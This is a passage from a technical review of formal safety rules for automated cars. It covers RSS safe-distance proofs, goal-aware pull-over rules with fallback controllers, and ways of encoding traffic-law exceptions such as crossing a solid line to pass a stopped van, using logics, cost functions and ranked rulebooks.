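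Each distance assumes the weakest braking in the stated range for the ego vehicle and the strongest for the front car. In the bottom row, the front car's braking has no upper limit, so the distances are the same as for a stationary front car. The distances of 2.2 and 1.4 m in the top row come from the corrected formula, since the original gives zero. The correction adds at most about 5 m to any distance in the full table, but the choice of domain can change the distance by hundreds of metres.

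Splitting a domain is worthwhile only if it shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can determine which part it is in. To do so, the car might have to test its brakes from time to time. It could also use indirect evidence, weighted by how likely a hazard is. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should assume a child will follow and slow down sharply. In near-freezing weather, it should assume there is ice on a bridge before it detects any. Manufacturers could start with cars that drive very cautiously almost everywhere, for instance below 20 km/h, and add less restrictive domains as they validate them.

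Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. They reply that engineers can prove the car is safe as long as it has chosen the right domain, and can separately estimate the probability that it has chosen correctly. They leave the mathematics of these choices to future work.

The separation is useful, but a change of domain causes a problem for the proof. Suppose the ego vehicle is following at the permitted 40.5 m on a dry road when it detects ice. If the front car still has good grip, the safe distance jumps to 695 m. The RSS proof assumes that the gap equals the safe distance at the moment it becomes unsafe, but here the gap is more than 650 m too short. The ego vehicle must therefore slow down and drop back before it reaches the ice. It can do this before a bridge in cold weather, but not before a spill of slime eels, another example from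 Koopman and colleagues.

### Checking RSS with a theorem prover

A designer who uses many domains needs a proof that holds for all their values. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, produced one with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer program with continuous motion. In their model, a control program repeatedly chooses the cars' accelerations, and differential equations describe how the cars then move. The braking rates and the response time are symbols, so one proof covers infinitely many combinations of values.

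Strauss and Mitsch proved two results for cars travelling in the same direction, and matching results for cars travelling towards each other in one lane. The first is that cars which start at a safe distance and follow the rules never collide. The proof relies on the fact that, after every round of the program, the rear car is behind the front car and would still stop behind it if the rear car braked at b and the front car braked at B. The arithmetic was too complicated for the prover to finish unaided in a reasonable time, so they broke it into smaller steps.

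The second result is that the safe distance is as small as possible. If the cars start even slightly closer, they can collide although both obey the limits. Any excess caution must therefore come from the values put into the formula.

Like the original, the proof assumes that b is smaller than B, so it doesn't cover the crash that Koopman and colleagues found. It doesn't cover sideways movement either. Cars must stop before reversing, but they can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, and Strauss and Mitsch left this case for later. Anyone copying their formula should check it against the original, because the printed version leaves out the square of the response time in the acceleration term and so agrees with RSS only when the response time is exactly one second.

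A proof about a model says nothing about a particular car's software until someone connects the two. RSS permits a range of accelerations, whereas real software has to choose one. Strauss and Mitsch proved that a simple controller, which always chooses the maximum acceleration while the gap is safe, stays within the permitted range and so inherits the safety proof. This is called refinement. They then defined a translation from such controllers into Python and proved that the Python program can reach only states that the model can also reach. (The proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.)

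The translation also lets engineers test a model they have not yet proved safe. Any crash in the Python simulation must also be possible in the formal model, so engineers can use the sequence of accelerations that led to it to find where the model needs repair. Strauss and Mitsch used monitors derived from the model to tell a bad model from bad software. The monitors raise an alarm when a car does something the model forbids, so a crash after an alarm points to the software, while a crash without one means that the model permitted it.

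They demonstrated the first kind with a deliberately faulty controller, which let the rear car accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor raised the alarm early enough that the proper response would have prevented the crash. Without the assumption that b is smaller than B, the fault in the distance formula would show up as the second kind. In the example with both cars at 30 m/s and a gap of 1 m, a rear car that holds its speed touches the front car after about 0.6 s. The formula still allows a gap of zero at that moment, so the monitor would raise no alarm.

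Strauss and Mitsch also used simulation to compare parameter values. When two cars drove towards each other, they stopped much closer together with a response time of 1 s than with 6 s. Both settings are safe according to the proof, so the choice between them depends on how people want cars to drive.

### Parameter values and real traffic

Mobileye presents this freedom as an advantage, since one country could require larger gaps for safety while another could prefer cars that fit more smoothly into traffic. Published values already differ widely. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to drone recordings of German motorways, with b chosen so that the safe distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb. Under this rule, drivers leave half their speed in km/h as a gap in metres, so a car at 100 km/h should leave 50 m. The table compares the resulting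 distance for two cars at this speed with the distances that other choices give.

| Values from | Response time | Acceleration | b | B | Safe distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, starting values | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 104 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
| Althoff and Lösch, human driver | 2 s | 0 | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56 m |
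| Althoff and Lösch, automated car | 0.3 s | 0 | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m |

Althoff and Lösch measured how much response time matters in real traffic. Some people argue that automated cars should not keep a safe distance, because other drivers would keep cutting into the gap. To test this, Althoff and Lösch used traffic recordings from June 2005 of 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on US Highway 101. They calculated how often the recorded gaps were unsafe for a human driver, and how often the same gaps would have been unsafe for an automated car that drove the same way but responded in 0.3 s.

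| Share of unsafe gaps | Boulevard, 2 s | Boulevard, 0.3 s | Highway, 2 s | Highway, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While following in a lane | 51.6% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Just after another vehicle merges in front | 48.3% | 10.6% | 78.6% | 14.1% |

The result barely changed with response times of 0.2 or 0.4 s. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance and still fit into existing traffic. They also found that drivers often merged into gaps that were already unsafe, so a shorter gap would not reliably keep others out.

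These figures do not apply directly to RSS, because the study assumed that both cars brake equally hard. If the ego vehicle had to brake at only 4 m/s², as in Intel's values, its safe distance at 100 km/h would rise from 8 to 57 m, even with a response time of 0.3 s. That is about the same as the study's safe distance for a human driver. A fast computer therefore shortens the gap to 8 m only if the formula also assumes that the car will brake hard, and hard braking is less comfortable and more dangerous for the car behind.

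Other researchers take the values from recorded driving. Huang, Elli and colleagues propose a method for doing this in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how nearby road users will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from their past movements and distinguishes between motorways and cities. The aim is to make the safety limits more realistic and less cautious.

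This is sensible for predicting traffic but would be risky as a basis for a safe distance, because drivers rarely brake as hard as they can. If the hardest braking in a recording were 3 m/s², a designer who used that figure for B would allow for ordinary slowing down but not for an emergency stop. If the ego vehicle's b were 6 m/s², the rear car would also brake harder than the front car in the calculation, and the original formula could again approve a gap in which the cars collide.

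## A car that stays safe but never reaches the hard shoulder

With the right values, the safe-distance formula keeps the ego vehicle from hitting the car ahead, but it does not ensure that the ego vehicle reaches its destination. In an emergency, failing to get there can also be unsafe. A car that lets its driver look away must be able to pull over by itself. *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) calls this ability essential for handing control back to a human.

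Suppose the ego vehicle has to stop on the hard shoulder 150 m ahead, with one lane of traffic in between. Every car is travelling at 10 m/s. In that lane, one car is 2 m behind the ego vehicle and another is 30 m ahead of it. With the example values from Hasuo's introduction to RSS, the safe distance at this speed is 10.9 m, so the ego vehicle may not cut in yet. Each lane change takes 3 s. The ego vehicle may not drop below 9 m/s until it is on the shoulder, where it brakes at 4 m/s².

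| What the ego vehicle does | Time until it may change lanes | Distance needed to stop on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 m/s | never | never stops there |
| Speeds up to 14.9 m/s, brakes back to 10 and merges in front | 3.7 s | 118 m |
| Slows to 9 m/s and merges behind | 10.2 s | 156 m |

All three comply with RSS. A cautious driver would probably try to drop back first, but the ego vehicle would fall behind at only 1 m/s, so it would overshoot the stopping place. Speeding up works if the ego vehicle starts within about 3 s. After that, neither manoeuvre works, even though the ego vehicle has kept every safe distance and broken no rule.

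### A rule with a goal

An ordinary RSS rule pairs a condition with a proper response that only has to prevent a crash. In 2023, Hasuo and colleagues extended this to what they call goal-aware RSS, in which the response must also reach a stated goal. For pulling over, the goal is to be stopped at the stopping place on the shoulder. Throughout the manoeuvre, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from every car ahead in any lane it occupies, even partly. It must also stay within the speed limit and brake no harder than the comfortable rate b.

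These requirements pull against each other. Speeding up creates a gap behind the ego vehicle, but it also uses up the distance to the car ahead and may leave the ego vehicle too fast to stop in time. Hasuo and colleagues therefore divide the manoeuvre into four sub-scenarios:

1. Adjust speed and position until there is a safe gap in the middle lane.
2. Move into the middle lane.
3. Move onto the shoulder.
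4. Stop at the stopping place.

The ego vehicle can merge in front of the nearer car or behind it. To merge in front, it can accelerate and then brake, accelerate and hold the top speed before braking, only accelerate, or only brake. To merge behind, it can either brake or brake and then hold a low speed. Each pattern has its own condition, and the finished rule joins these conditions with "or". If at least one condition is true, the ego vehicle can reach the shoulder by following the matching pattern.

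The rule therefore does not oblige the ego vehicle to pass the other car while it still has time to drop back. Once it no longer has time, passing is the only option left. The duty to stay out of a junction or be let through had the same either-or form, but being let through depended on other drivers. Here the ego vehicle can do either itself, as long as the others hold their speed.

### Working backwards from the shoulder

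To derive the conditions, Hasuo and colleagues use a program logic called differential Floyd–Hoare logic, or dFHL. Floyd–Hoare logic is a classic method for proving that a computer program does what it should. The new version adds differential equations, so that a program can describe a moving car, and it is closely related to the logic behind the prover KeYmaera X. Its basic statement has four parts:

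{A} α {B} : S

This means that if the condition A is true at the start, then the response α ends, the goal B is true when it ends, and the safety requirement S is true throughout. If α did not have to end, a car that drove on forever would satisfy any goal.

The derivation begins with the last sub-scenario, in which the ego vehicle is on the shoulder at speed v, a distance D from the stopping place. Its response is to hold its speed for a while and then brake at b.

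1. A car braking from v at the rate b travels v²/(2b). It therefore has to start braking when D = v²/(2b).
2. While it brakes, D and v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v. They stay equal, so D reaches zero exactly when the speed does.
3. While it holds its speed, D shrinks and v²/(2b) stays the same. If D starts out at least as large, and the car is moving, the two become equal after a finite time.

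The condition for the last sub-scenario is therefore v > 0 and v²/(2b) ≤ D. At 10 m/s, with b = 4 m/s², D must be at least 12.5 m.

This condition becomes part of the goal for the previous sub-scenario, in which the car moves onto the shoulder. That move must end with the car on the shoulder, still moving and able to stop in time. Hasuo and colleagues let the car hold its speed during the move and brake if necessary. They derive the same inequality, v²/(2b) ≤ D, along with requirements about the car ahead.

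At low speeds, that is not quite enough. They allow 3 s for a lane change, but a car that starts one at 10 m/s with 12.5 m left has to brake at once and stops after 2.5 s. It would be at the right place along the road, possibly with part of the car still in the traffic lane. To finish the lane change before it stops, it also needs

D > v·t − v²/(2b)

where t is the time for the lane change. In this example, that makes 17.5 m. A designer would add this inequality to the condition and carry it back through the earlier sub-scenarios.

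A prover that checked every step would have rejected the shorter condition. Hasuo and colleagues used Mathematica for the algebra but applied the rules of the logic by hand. For the pattern in which the car accelerates, holds the top speed and brakes, the formulas can run to dozens of lines, because the car has to end up far enough from two cars in the next lane, keep its distance from a third in its own, and still be able to stop in time.

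The finished rule combines dozens of inequalities that a computer can check easily but a person can hardly read. This is a drawback for rules that Hasuo presents as "mathematical traffic laws", with proofs the public can check and a role in settling liability. A court can follow an argument about whether a driver kept a safe distance, but it would have more trouble with one about which of several patterns was still available two seconds before a car missed the shoulder.

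### Switching between a planner and a proved fallback

The car does not have to follow these patterns all the time. In the simplex architecture, an ordinary planner drives while a decision module keeps checking the rule's condition. When the condition is about to become false, the module hands control to a simple fallback controller, which carries out the proper response. Once the condition holds again with some margin, the planner resumes driving.

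The safety proof covers only the fallback, the switching and the motion of the cars. It does not depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a learned system that nobody knows how to verify. But the module must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed.

Hasuo compares three versions of a car in two simulated pull-over scenarios:

| | Planner alone | Planner with the original RSS rule | Planner with the goal-aware rule |
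|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | cuts in dangerously | does not reach the shoulder | brakes, merges behind and reaches the shoulder |
| Second scenario | reaches the shoulder safely but slowly | reaches the shoulder safely but slowly | speeds up and merges in front |

The first scenario confirms that a car can follow the original rule and still miss the shoulder. The remedy in that case was to brake with a plan for what came next. Speeding up helped only in the second scenario, where the car would have reached the shoulder anyway but got there sooner. In that scenario, the fallback took over from a planner that would have succeeded, because the module switches when the guarantee is about to lapse, which can happen well before failure is certain. Two chosen scenarios cannot show how often cars following the original rule miss the shoulder, or how often the fallback replaces a planner that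 would have succeeded.

### When the other cars change speed

The goal-aware rule assumes that all the other cars hold their speed. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, added a second fallback for when they do not. It follows the original RSS rule, so it avoids collisions and gives up on the shoulder for the time being. They extended dFHL to separate what the car may assume from what it guarantees, and obtained two guarantees:

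- If the other cars hold their speed, the ego vehicle keeps its safe distances and ends up at the stopping place.
- If they change speed, it still avoids collisions, provided that the cars behind it keep a safe distance.

The second guarantee doesn't specify where the car ends up. The car could be in a live traffic lane, past the last place to stop.

Eberhart and colleagues tested this design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda, which generates many short paths at each step and chooses the best-scoring one. They varied the stopping place, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. There were no collisions, and the ego vehicle reached the shoulder in every setting where no other car braked.

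In two runs, another car did brake. In both, the ego vehicle started at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s. As in the example above, one car in the next lane was 2 m behind and another 30 m ahead. In the first run, with the stopping place 180 m away, the goal-aware fallback soon took over and accelerated to merge in front. The car 30 m ahead then braked briefly, so the second fallback took over and braked too. Once that car stopped braking, the goal-aware fallback resumed, merged in front and reached the stopping place.

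In the second run, the stopping place was only 120 m away and the other car braked for 2 s. Merging in front was no longer safe, so the ego vehicle braked, merged behind it and still reached the shoulder. These runs show that the car can recover and change its plan. Eberhart and colleagues do not report how many simulations they ran, how often the car missed the shoulder when others braked, or how much the interventions affected travel time and comfort.

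The ego vehicle may not have needed to speed up in the first run. With the values from the example above, it could have held 14 m/s for another 1.7 s and then braked to 10 m/s, which would have put it far enough ahead to merge. However, the four patterns for merging in front do not include holding speed and then braking, so a fallback restricted to them has to accelerate. Adding this gentler pattern would be safe, since a new pattern only widens the range of situations the rule covers and leaves the existing proofs intact.

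The goal-aware fallback keeps control only while the acceleration of every other car is exactly zero. If another driver slows down to make room, this assumption is broken and the collision-avoiding fallback takes over. In the first run, that fallback braked in the original lane, so the ego vehicle could fail to use the space the other driver made. Measured accelerations are also never exactly zero, so a real car would need a tolerance, and the proof would have to be extended to cover it.

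### A proof that allows the car never to arrive

Another problem with switching is that two controllers could keep handing control to each other forever, even if each behaved correctly while in charge. For the complete design, with the planner and both fallbacks, Eberhart and colleagues prove only partial correctness, meaning that if the manoeuvre ends while the other cars hold their speed, the car is at the stopping place. They do not prove that the manoeuvre ends, so a car that stayed safe but never reached the shoulder would be consistent with their proof.

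Two proposed remedies stop the endless switching between controllers. One is to count the switches and leave the fallback in charge after a fixed number. The other is to use timers, so that the fallback runs for a minimum time whenever it takes over and keeps control for good after an overall deadline. However, if the fallback only avoids collisions, the car may still never reach the hard shoulder.

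### The effort of building the rules

Someone has to derive a new rule for each kind of scenario. Even with a single lane, the proof in dFHL depends on finding a fact that stays true throughout the manoeuvre, in this case that the gap exceeds the safe distance calculated for the remaining response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not use this fact in their original proof, and Hasuo and colleagues describe such facts as hard to find.

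They also tried their method on another emergency stop, on a road with three traffic lanes and a shoulder. There are two possible stopping places, and a parked car may be blocking the first. The ego vehicle can detect the parked car only within a limited range, assumed to be at least 50 m. It must use the first place if it is free and otherwise the second. This took six sub-scenarios, including one in which the ego vehicle stays in the third lane until the first place comes into range. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and can see only 50 m, it must be travelling at 20 m/s or less when the first place comes into range to be able to stop there.

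The road model records which lane a car is in but not its position within the lane, and a car changing lanes counts as occupying both. Hasuo and colleagues consider this simplification reasonable for motorways that are not too busy. In dense traffic, reserving two lanes for 3 s at a time could make most gaps unusable.

The method does not ensure that a rule is useful. A condition that is never true passes every check, because the response then never has to work. A rule that leaves out a good pattern is also correct, but it applies less often. Hasuo and colleagues suggest imitating human drivers and adding patterns over time. If none of the conditions is true when the emergency begins, the rule gives the car no way to reach the shoulder, and only the original RSS duties apply.

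*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to junctions, where a manoeuvre can branch in more ways than on a motorway. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) returns to the pull-over rule and uses a different tool, Event-B, to model the switching architecture. In Event-B, engineers start with an abstract model and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new model agrees with the previous one.

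## A stopped vehicle and a line that may not be crossed

A delivery van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane. A solid centre line runs beside it, and the lane on the other side is empty. If the software's only rule about solid lines is never to cross them, the ego vehicle has to wait until the van leaves, even if the van's driver has gone home.

In DAU a duty lapses when the car cannot fulfil it, but this car can obey the line rule indefinitely by standing still. Rule 5 of RSS, which lets a car ignore lane markings to avoid a crash, doesn't permit crossing the line either, because the car has room to stop.

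In *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012), Morignot and Nashashibi described a car stuck in this way between a continuous line and a pavement. A human driver might wait, check that the opposite lane is empty and cross the line. Morignot and Nashashibi wanted an automated vehicle to be able to make the same decision.

### How British and German law treat the van

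The strict version of the rule misstates the law in Great Britain. Rule 129 of The Highway Code prohibits drivers from crossing a solid white line on their side of the centre, except to enter premises or a side road when it is safe. It also lets them cross the line, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

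Under German law, a person decides whether a driverless car may proceed when it could do so only by breaking traffic law. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), says the car must first put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which a Bundestag committee proposed to define as a standstill at the safest possible place. The car then suggests manoeuvres to a remote human supervisor and sends data about the situation. If the supervisor approves one, the car carries it out by itself.

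In its explanatory notes, the government discusses almost exactly this case, a stationary obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and then pass it one after another. The government calls this only a *supposed* breach of the rules, and expects that driverless cars will at first be unable to resolve such situations alone.

The supervisor can allow the car to cross the line, but the car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. One supervisor may look after several cars, so a car on a street full of delivery vans could still wait some time for an answer. These sections have since become law, and an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022) on operating such cars took effect in July 2022. In 2026, the Bundestag's research service described Germany as a pioneer in legislation on automated driving.

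### Writing the exceptions into the rule

The simplest revision is to copy the legal exceptions into the formula. If c means "the car crosses the solid line", the strict rule is □¬c. A British version would be:

□(c ⇒ access ∨ (necessary ∧ clear ∧ (stationary ∨ slow)))

Here "access" means that the car needs to enter premises or a side road and can do so safely. "Slow" covers the cycle, the horse and the maintenance vehicle. The car may now pass the van if the far lane is clear, but not if another car is approaching.

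The formula works only if its list of exceptions is complete. A fallen tree is not a stationary vehicle, and a tractor moving at 5 mph is neither stationary nor one of the three slow road users, so the car would have to stay behind both. In 1968, Commercial Motor's *Double white lines* listed two further exceptions in the British regulations, for avoiding an accident and for circumstances outside the driver's control. The second might cover the tree, but a programmer who worked only from rule 129 would leave that exception out.

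The list can also allow too much. Cars queuing at a red light are stationary too, and only the word "necessary" stops the ego vehicle from overtaking the whole queue on the wrong side of the road. A programmer has to replace that word with something a computer can check, such as how long the other vehicle has stood still, whether its hazard lights are on or whether anyone is in the driver's seat. Each of these tests will sometimes be wrong.

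Long lists of exceptions are also hard to maintain. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a case study of Dutch law, therefore suggests that engineers first encode the rules in the same structure as the statute, with general rules, exceptions and priorities between them. A program can then translate this version into one with explicit exceptions. For the van, the result would look like this:

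- If the line is solid and there is no exception, the car must not cross.
- There is an exception if and only if the car needs to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear, or a police officer directs the car across, or one of the other listed conditions is true.

The "if and only if" closes the list, so the car treats any unlisted situation as having no exception. An engineer can link the car's behaviour to this version and keep the first for comparison with the statute. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) similarly proposes keeping the road rules separate from the software that makes driving decisions.

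### Letting a specific rule defeat a general one

The first version in Prakken's scheme needs a logic that tolerates conflicting rules. Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and others developed, is one candidate. Its conclusions are provisional, and a rule's conclusion can fail if another rule opposes it. For the van, two rules are enough:

- *ban*: solid line ⇒ [F] cross
- *van*: stationary vehicle, road clear, crossing necessary ⇒ [P] cross

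[F] means "forbidden" and [P] means "permitted". The arrow marks a defeasible rule, which contrary evidence can defeat. The logic also has strict rules, such as "a motorbike is a vehicle", which have no exceptions. A separate *superiority relation* specifies which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Lawyers usually give precedence to the more specific rule, but here the person who encodes the rules has to state that priority explicitly.

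| Priority | Van stopped, road clear | Van stopped, car approaching |
|---|---|---|
| *van* defeats *ban* | the car may cross | the car may not cross |
| *ban* defeats *van* | the car may not cross | the car may not cross |
| None stated | no conclusion | the car may not cross |

When another car is approaching, the *van* rule does not apply, so there is no conflict and the ban stands. The ban also stands if the car cannot confirm that the road is clear, which is a sensible default. If the road is clear and neither rule is given priority, neither the ban nor the permission follows from the logic. The car will then cross if its other software allows everything that is not forbidden, and wait if that software requires express permission.

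*Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) uses this logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Rule 141 forbids drivers to overtake a vehicle on its left, with exceptions for cyclists, vehicles turning right and stationary vehicles, among others. Each exception becomes a rule that permits overtaking and has priority over the ban.

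To test the encoding, the researchers built a program that checks whether a manoeuvre is legal and compared its results with the judgments of ordinary drivers and experts. The test covered 40 overtaking manoeuvres in eight traffic scenarios. Each scenario had one clearly legal, one clearly illegal and three borderline manoeuvres.

| | Agreement on whether it was legal | Agreement on the reason |
|---|---|---|
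| Clear manoeuvres (16) | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline manoeuvres (24) | 59% | 59% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues plausibly take the 59% as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. But a coin toss would agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the result is little evidence that the program sets its thresholds for words such as "safely" correctly. The participants judged legality and were not asked which of two conflicting rules should take priority. There was also no official answer to compare with, because in Australia only the courts can interpret the law authoritatively.

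The printed encoding also contains a slip in the exception for stationary vehicles. Under the statute, a driver may pass a vehicle on the left if it "is stationary and can be safely overtaken to the left". The encoding instead requires that the driver can safely overtake it *in a marked lane*, a condition that belongs to another exception. On a road without marked lanes, a car that followed the encoding would stay behind a stopped vehicle that the law allows it to pass.

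Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, who formalised part of German traffic law, use the term *congruence problem* for the general difficulty of making the rule in the system mean the same as the rule in the law. Bhuiyan and colleagues did all their encoding by hand. They first defined the basic statements, then identified what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, then found the if-then structure, and finally wrote the rules in the logic. They cite an earlier finding that several people who encode the same text produce very different results, but agree more if they share a method and a naming convention. Automating the work, for instance with a language model, would save labour, but somebody would still have to check each exception against the statute.

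Even a perfect encoding of the law only permits the car to cross the line. A car that stays behind the van forever also obeys the law, so something other than the encoded law has to make it pass.

### Putting a price on the line

A controller can include a reason to move if it weighs the line against the delay. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare two ways of building a rule into a controller that repeatedly plans the next few seconds of driving. A *constraint* excludes every plan that breaks the rule. A *cost* makes such plans less attractive, and the controller chooses the plan with the lowest total. A basic cost function for steering is

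J = C₁·Σ e(i)² + C₂·Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

where e(i) is the distance from the desired path at moment i and δ is the steering angle. The weights C₁ and C₂ determine how far the car may stray from its path for the sake of smoother steering. A designer can add further terms for crossing a line or for losing time.

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle in its lane. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, or very high penalties for crossing them, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. They point out that the car and the obstacle then form a larger obstacle for everyone behind. With a low penalty for crossing the centre line, as in a passing zone, the car went round on the left, while a hard constraint against collisions kept it clear of oncoming traffic. Where poor visibility makes the opposite lane too dangerous, they suggest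 keeping the penalty for crossing the centre line high and letting the car use the shoulder if that is safe.

Gerdes and Thornton propose that automated cars treat traffic laws as costs and collision avoidance as a constraint. They argue that people already treat traffic laws as costs, since drivers in cities cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle, and drivers on motorways often exceed the speed limit a little. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, includes an experiment with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

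A common compromise is a *soft constraint*, which holds unless no plan can satisfy all the constraints, in which case breaking it carries a high penalty. This suits a car that must either cross the line or crash. It doesn't help the car behind the van, because standing still satisfies every constraint. To let that car pass, the designer has to give crossing the line an ordinary penalty from the start.

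The car can still get stuck under these penalties. Suppose each second across the line adds 10 points, each second of waiting adds 1 point, and passing the van takes 6 s. If the van stays for two minutes, waiting adds 120 points and crossing only 60. But if the controller plans just 10 s ahead, it compares 10 points for waiting with 60 for crossing, so it waits, and ten seconds later it does the same again. If the designer raises the waiting penalty to 7 points per second, the car crosses immediately, even if the van is about to leave. A waiting penalty that rises with the time already spent waiting would solve both problems. But if it rises without limit, it will eventually outweigh any penalty for crossing, including the higher one at a blind bend.

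Weights can also let many small breaches outweigh a serious one. Suppose the van leaves just enough room for the car to squeeze past inside its own lane, within arm's reach of the driver unloading it. If the penalty is 50 points for passing a person that closely and 60 points for spending 6 s across the line, the car squeezes past. Raising the penalty for the close pass to 200 points fixes this for one van. But if a row of vans takes more than 20 s to pass, the penalty for crossing the line exceeds 200 points and the car squeezes past again, even though the opposite lane is still empty.

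Making the more important cost several orders of magnitude larger than the others can destabilize the calculation and lead to abrupt or extreme control inputs, as Gerdes and Thornton explain.

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he argues that an automated car should break the law only if necessary to avoid a collision. Under this principle, a car in Britain may still pass the van, because passing it is legal. Where the law has no such exception, the car has to wait. This makes it more important to encode the exceptions correctly.

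### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank rules to avoid trade-offs between important and unimportant ones. They developed the method for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

In their system, a *rule* is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, zero if the outcome complies and more the worse it breaks the rule. An outcome includes the movements of all road users. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y under this condition:

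*For every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly than y.*

No outcome counts as impossible or absolutely forbidden. If every option is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

One of their examples is close to the case of the van. A vehicle has stopped ahead, and the car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary. (They also include a longer path across the boundary, which always ranks below the shorter one.) Three rules matter, each with the value 1 if the car breaks it:

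| Outcome | Blocked by the vehicle | Crosses the line | Too close to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeezes past | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Crosses the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Censi and colleagues always put the blockage rule first and compare two orderings of the other rules. The last row and last column of the table below extend their example to a strict line rule and a fully blocked lane.

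| Priority, highest first | There is room to squeeze past | The lane is fully blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage, line, clearance | squeezes past | crosses |
| Blockage, clearance, line | crosses | crosses |
| Line, blockage, clearance | squeezes past | waits indefinitely |

If the blockage rule comes first and the other two are not ranked against each other, squeezing past the van and crossing the line are incomparable, and the planner may do either. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it leaves details to the developers. It also means two cars with the same official rulebook may respond differently to the same van.

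Once the order is complete, a planner can keep the paths that break the highest rule least, then, among these, the paths that break the next rule least, and so on. Researchers had been developing this method, called least-violation planning, since at least 2013. Censi and colleagues ran such a planner for their test car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle ahead. They measured clearance violations as the number of metres by which the car fell short of a required gap. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first, and stayed in the lane but passed closer to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked first. The experiment confirms that the order changes the path as intended, but it does not test which order is better.

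In a second experiment, the planner received false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, making a crash unavoidable. Both were approaching at 1 m/s, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's fault counted as worse than collisions that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

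In the second version, the car accepts a harder crash to avoid being at fault, however large the difference in speed. The same can happen with the van. Suppose the required clearance is 1.5 m, and the car can pass a row of parked vans within its lane at a distance of 1.49 m. If clearance ranks above the line, the car will drive across the solid line for the whole length of the row to gain one centimetre. If the line ranks higher, the car will pass within a few centimetres of vans if that is the only way to keep a wheel from briefly touching the line.

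A designer can reduce this problem by ignoring very small breaches, or by giving two rules the same rank and combining them into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues used a weighted sum in a third experiment, in which a stopped vehicle prevented the car from changing lanes well before a junction. They added a penalty for changing lanes close to the junction to a penalty for turning sharply, and the car's path depended on the weight given to the sharp-turn penalty. The sum makes small breaches count for less, but it brings back the trade-offs that the ranking was meant to exclude.

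How a rule measures a breach also matters. If the line rule gives 1 for any crossing and 0 otherwise, a car that has crossed the line gets the same score however long it takes to return. Censi and colleagues make a similar point about speed limits and recommend measuring how long the car breaks the limit, and perhaps by how much.

Rulebooks also treat a legal exception differently from how defeasible logic does. In a rulebook, a car that crosses the line to pass the van breaks the line rule to satisfy a higher one, even though British law permits the crossing. This difference could matter after an accident, when a court or an insurer looks at the car's records. A designer could remove it by writing the legal exceptions into the line rule, so that a permitted crossing has a violation value of zero.

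Someone also has to rank the rules. The nuTonomy cars used about 15, but Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, so they propose sorting the rules into about a dozen groups and ranking the groups. Human safety comes first, but they consider most of the remaining order open to debate. They want public discussion and regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. Their method supports this division because, as they prove, a manufacturer can rank previously unranked rules, combine rules of equal rank or add new ones at the bottom without reversing any preference in the original rulebook.

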